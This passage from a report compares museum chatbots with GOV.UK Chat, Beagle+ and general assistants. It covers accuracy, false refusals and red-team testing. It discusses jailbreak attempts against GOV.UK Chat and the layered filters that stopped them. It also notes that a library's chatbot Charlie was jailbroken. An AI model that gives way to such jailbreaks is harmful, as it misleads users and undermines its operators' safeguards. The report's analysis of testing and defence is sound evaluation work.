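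He first wanted to build a better search engine, then found that letting objects speak was a compelling way to teach history. Some of the answers are sensible. When a reviewer asked an Egyptian cat figure about its favourite food, it replied that it was made of terracotta and didn't eat. The Museums Association's *Web-based app* (2025) praised the site's speed but called its relationship to the British Museum slightly confusing, because the site is an interface for the museum's collection but has no connection to the museum. If a reviewer for a museum magazine found this confusing, ordinary visitors may well assume that the museum approved the answers.

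Talmi also claimed that the objects have "complete knowledge about themselves and their origins". Catalogue records are rarely complete, and many give only a dealer's name and a date of purchase. He invites visitors to ask how an object ended up in the museum, which is disputed internationally for some of the British Museum's holdings. If the chatbot's reply is one-sided, the people who want the object back might blame the museum.

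The British Museum can't read these conversations, change the system prompt or switch the site off. If it corrects a record, Talmi's copy may keep the old version. Article 50 wouldn't solve the problem, because it requires a provider to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not that the museum had no part in it.

Hardaker reports that the project also alarmed other museums, and Thomas said colleagues at London Museum were worried that Clio would get a similar response. Attitudes may have softened since. Museum Week's *Data, Dialogue, and Disruption* (2026) advertised an online conversation with Talmi for June 2026.

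The museum could publish a list of its official chatbots and ask outside developers to state clearly that they are independent of the museum. It could also offer them a live connection to its database, as the V&A is trying, so that corrections reach their chatbots without developers having to copy the records again. Closing the online catalogue would be a poor response, since researchers would lose access and existing copies of the records would stay in circulation.

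Some material needs stronger protection. Restitution Matters' *Museums, AI consultants and visitors…* discusses whether the communities that objects come from can stop a chatbot from answering. It describes Mukurtu, software that more than 600 Indigenous groups use to decide who may see their digitised heritage, including by restricting some items by season, gender or family. But an independent developer who copies a public website can ignore a community's preferences, even if they are written in the record. A museum therefore has to ask the community before publishing knowledge that the community wants to restrict, because the museum can't recall the copies afterwards.

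## Comparison with specialised chatbots in public services

Museums have published few error rates for their chatbots, so it is hard to tell how far their experience applies elsewhere. Some public services have measured their chatbots' errors better. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, answers questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, where a mistake can cost someone money. Much like a museum's collection guide, it searches a fixed body of text and has an LLM write the reply.

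### How GOV.UK Chat answers

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, software first removes documents that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot. It then splits the remaining pages, about 100,000, at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages.

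Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system gives the model each passage along with the headings above it on the page. The model can therefore tell which benefit a sentence such as "You must apply within 28 days" refers to. The search compares embeddings, then adjusts the ranking by document type so that current guidance comes first. A museum could use the same method to rank a curator's recent essay above a catalogue card from 1920.

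The chatbot uses simple pattern matching to reject any message containing a phone number, email address or card number, but this does not catch names or illnesses, which have no such pattern. An LLM then chooses from a fixed set of responses, depending on whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer. A separate check blocks inappropriate questions. Another LLM checks each answer before the user sees it.

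The developers also tell the model to ignore its training and use only GOV.UK content. As with London Museum's Clio, this instruction can't remove what the model has learned, which is one reason to check the finished answer as well.

All this takes an average of 10.7 seconds. People using the chatbot to avoid a phone call may not mind, but that would be a long time to wait for a talking statue to reply. In tests, users responded well to seeing the start of each answer early, but the developers would have to redesign some of the safety checks before offering this.

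### Accuracy, refusals and attacks

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks.

Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest, which the developers credit to their own work and to better models. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of those that failed answered only part of the question. The Government Digital Service doesn't report how many of the remaining 10% were false and how many were incomplete. Museums that copy this method should count the two separately, because leaving out a vase's height does no harm, whereas a government chatbot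 that leaves out a deadline can cause someone to lose a benefit.

The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, the share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is:

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79%

Another 9% get an inaccurate answer and 12% get none. Not all of that 12% are false refusals, since the guidance may not cover every detail of a question. But in the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased the question, so the developers had the chatbot ask for clarification. This is a better response to an unclear question than the stock refusals that annoyed people in Copenhagen.

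The user ratings are much weaker evidence. In the app pilot, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful, but the survey analysis included only 45 people, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

Users made 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat during the pilots, and the Government Digital Service says its safeguards stopped them all. This is a far better result than Charlie's in its first days. However, by the 3/n rule, no successes in 508 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6%, even if future attackers are no more skilful. If a million questions contained jailbreak attempts at the same rate as in the pilots, there would be about 19,000 attempts, of which up to about 110 could succeed.

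If the developers counted only the attempts that their filters caught, their total would leave out any jailbreak that fooled the filters. They also read samples of the conversations, which would reveal some of these jailbreaks but probably not all. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models for dangers, was among the testers that attacked the chatbot before the app pilot. DSIT reports that the testers found it resilient overall but said nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

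### Lawyers' review of Beagle+

People's Law School, a charity that explains the law to the public in British Columbia, relaunched its chatbot as Beagle+ in February 2024. The chatbot retrieves passages from the charity's two websites. It can explain someone's rights and possible next steps, but it can't tell them what to do, because that would be legal advice.

People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes how three lawyers tested the organisation's chatbot before its relaunch. They used 42 questions from real people, chosen for their difficulty. The websites didn't answer 17 of them, and another five required up-to-date knowledge of the law. Staff wrote an ideal response to each question beforehand. The lawyers then marked every reply separately for safety and helpfulness. A reply was safe if it was right on points that affect someone's rights or what they should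 do next, so a slightly wrong name for an agency didn't make it unsafe.

| Version tested in 2023 | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, first prompt | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, first prompt | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, second prompt | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, second prompt, lower temperature | 39 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
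| GPT-4, third prompt | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third prompt | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

The third prompt told the model to link to its sources and write at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old. With GPT-4, the number of very valuable answers rose from 1 to 10, and with GPT-4 Turbo it reached 25. The safety results are harder to interpret because a difference of one or two answers could be chance. Lowering the temperature, which should make replies more predictable, didn't make them safer here. The last version was the most helpful, but it still gave one very unsafe answer, while the version before it gave none.

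Beagle+ now runs on a much newer model, so these scores don't describe its current performance, but the method is still worth copying. Museums could write ideal answers to their own hardest questions, including many that their collections can't answer, and grade serious errors, such as a wrong death toll, differently from minor ones, such as a rounded date.

The lawyers kept reviewing after the launch, and by August 2025 they had read every conversation, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025). It also reports that the charity was trying out an AI tool to reduce that work. More than 6,000 people used Beagle+ in 2024, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice*. If each had one conversation that took five minutes to check, the lawyers would have needed about 500 hours. A small charity managed this because its chatbot had fairly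 few users. The simulated Theodore Roosevelt had nearly as many visitors in two weeks as Beagle+ had users in all of 2024.

### General chatbots on voting rules

General assistants also answer questions about public services, but the services have not chosen the sources these assistants use. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search summaries. The researchers used the exact wording of popular election searches on Google.

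Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance by making them miss a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

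The 13.9% voting figure and GOV.UK Chat's 10% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that a specialised chatbot is only slightly better. GOV.UK Chat's markers also fail incomplete answers, while the voting figure counts only wrong or outdated facts. The two tests used different questions in different countries, and nobody has run the same questions through both systems. GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude models, so Claude's poor result on voting probably depends heavily on the system around the model and the questions people asked.

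The sources differ as well. GOV.UK's guidance is all on one website. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that American voting rules vary by state, and often by county, and can change between elections. A museum catalogue, like GOV.UK, has one publisher, but Clio's trouble with dates shows that one publisher can still be inconsistent.

False refusals were also much more common in Spanish. On the same voting questions, 32% of the Spanish responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. A museum that measures false refusals only in its main language could easily miss a gap like this.

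### Five points of comparison

| | Museums and archives | GOV.UK Chat | Beagle+ | General chatbots on voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a wrong answer | Usually small: nobody is known to have lost money or data through Charlie. Higher for atrocities or visitors at risk | Money or time: people ask about tax, benefits and visas | Legal rights: lawyers found 1 very unsafe answer in 42 in the last version tested | A vote: 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter |
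| Users' motive to manipulate | Mostly amusement: users turned Charlie into Doctor Who | Little to gain, but 508 recorded attempts | Probably low: a user who obtains false information mainly harms themselves | Low for voters. Higher for outsiders, who can exploit gaps in reliable sources, according to ISD | 
| Agreement on what is correct | Good for dates, poor for motives and opinions: historians still debate why Nelböck killed Schlick | Good: markers compare answers with published guidance | Fairly good: staff wrote ideal answers first | Good once someone finds the current local rule |
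| Supply of expert reviewers | Strong on some subjects, thin across a whole collection: MUSEO's testers had seven months for ten objects | Strong for a sample: staff reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot | Strong at low volume: lawyers read every conversation until at least August 2025 | Weak: outside researchers checked a sample |
| What the system can reach or do | Usually public records: Charlie can't take actions | Public guidance; no decisions or actions, according to DSIT | Two websites; information only | A wide range of sources: the test recorded 1.57 million citations |

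Museums' experience with manipulation is more useful to other sectors than the table might suggest. GOV.UK Chat can't approve a benefit, so users can't get one approved by tricking it, yet people tried to jailbreak it roughly once in every 52 questions. Pranksters evidently don't need a reward, so institutions in any sector can expect them. But museums' experience with pranksters is little help in understanding attackers who want money or votes, who will try for longer and may prefer to plant false information in the sources. Museums also have little experience of chatbots that can issue payments or change records.

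Lessons about accuracy carry over less well, because the experts are assessing different kinds of answers. A civil servant can check an answer about childcare against the published rule, but there is no such rule for checking an answer about a murderer's motive. Museums are therefore a good place to develop ways of assessing contested answers, but their chatbots' error rates are a poor guide to those of a benefits chatbot.

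Government chatbots also face contested questions. The United States launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. At first, it contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it soon stopped answering some political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered. It continued to correct some of his other claims. Narrowing a chatbot's scope can hide an inconvenient answer without making any answer false. A national museum could come under pressure to do this if its government dislikes an account of colonial rule, and an accuracy score wouldn't reveal the change.

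### Whether low-stakes chatbots are a good place to learn

Supporters of starting with low-stakes chatbots argue that people have to learn from real users somewhere, and that they can learn from a mistake about a vase without causing much harm. The team behind the Warsaw exhibition, for example, learned within a month how many visitors' questions were off topic or incomplete.

GOV.UK Chat's history partly supports this view. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, including an exercise in which colleagues across government tried to break the system. The developers then tested it with a dozen users before inviting 1,000. The same agency's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), published as the first of the two large pilots began, reports that the developers had already encountered jailbreaks in internal testing and argues that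 testing in the open would reveal more weaknesses. But they were testing a government chatbot on people with questions for the government. They lowered the stakes by limiting the number of users and warning them about errors, and kept the same subject matter. An agency that can run such limited trials will learn more from them than from a museum's chatbot.

Critics reply that mild consequences leave faults unreported. Suppose a museum's chatbot and a benefits chatbot each give 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong. In the museum, a tenth of the 200 misinformed people notice and one in 20 of those complains. Among the benefits claimants, half find out when an application fails and a fifth of those complain. (These rates are invented.)

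Museum: 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 complaint

Benefits: 200 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 20 complaints

The two chatbots are equally inaccurate, but the museum receives almost no complaints that could alert it to the errors. Its managers might therefore sincerely recommend the supplier to a hospital.

The criticism is right about complaints, but it doesn't apply only to museums. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) examined real health conversations from four countries and found that roughly one in five were high-risk. Clinicians, relatives and regulators can't see these private conversations go wrong, so even faults with serious consequences can go unreported. The study also found that safety did not improve with newer ChatGPT models, so a hospital or a museum can't assume that an upgrade will fix faults that nobody reported.

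False confidence can also arise in high-stakes settings. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients at a primary care clinic talked with the medical chatbot AMIE while a physician watched each conversation live. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety. This is reassuring about ordinary appointments, but no patient in the study was sent to emergency care, so the result doesn't show how AMIE would respond to a patient who needed it. Similarly, if a museum's chatbot has run for a year without a question about suicide, that record doesn't show how it would answer one.

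Low-stakes deployments are useful for learning how people talk to a chatbot and how they try to break it, if staff read the conversations instead of waiting for complaints. They are a poor basis for deciding that a system is safe enough for medicine or welfare benefits. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises officials to consider both the level of risk and the potential for learning when planning an evaluation. By that standard, a museum chatbot with mild risks may still deserve a careful test, because others could learn from it.

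### Who publishes test results

Organisations can learn from each other's chatbot tests only if they can see the results. People's Law School has published the most useful material of the organisations compared here. Its dataset includes the questions, the ideal answers, all seven sets of replies and the lawyers' marks, so another organisation can check whether it agrees with the marks. The Government Digital Service published its accuracy rate, answer rate and sample sizes, but its 2026 posts don't include the answers that failed. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, has released a dataset and code for testing how well general models answer questions about UK government services.

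Museums have published some results too. Researchers wrote up the tests at the Workers Museum and in Warsaw as studies, so detailed figures are available, and London Museum has been frank about Clio's faults. But the accounts of how Clio, the London Transport Museum's poster and MUSEO were tested don't include an error rate, so nobody can compare their results with GOV.UK Chat's 90%.

The gap is smaller for incidents. The Library Board of Queensland recorded Charlie's jailbreaks and the two-hour repair in its annual report, which is more than many organisations would do. The Government Digital Service reports how many attacks it blocked, but not what users typed or which jailbreaks had worked in internal testing. Outsiders supplied much of the other evidence. Journalists and pranksters exposed Charlie, and a nonprofit commissioned the voting test. The physician Céline Gounder asked America.gov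 37 health questions and published the results within a day of its launch, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026). A small museum's chatbot is unlikely to attract such thorough outside testing, so its own staff have more reason to publish what they find.

British central government departments must publish a record of certain algorithmic tools, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages the rest of the public sector to do the same. The record for GOV.UK Chat lists the models, the person responsible and the main risks. It gives no accuracy figure, only a statement that the chatbot beats "industry standards". A publicly funded museum that used the same form would tell visitors a good deal about how its chatbot works, but it should also attach its test questions, the chatbot's replies and the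 experts' marks. It could withhold any successful jailbreaks until the supplier has fixed them.
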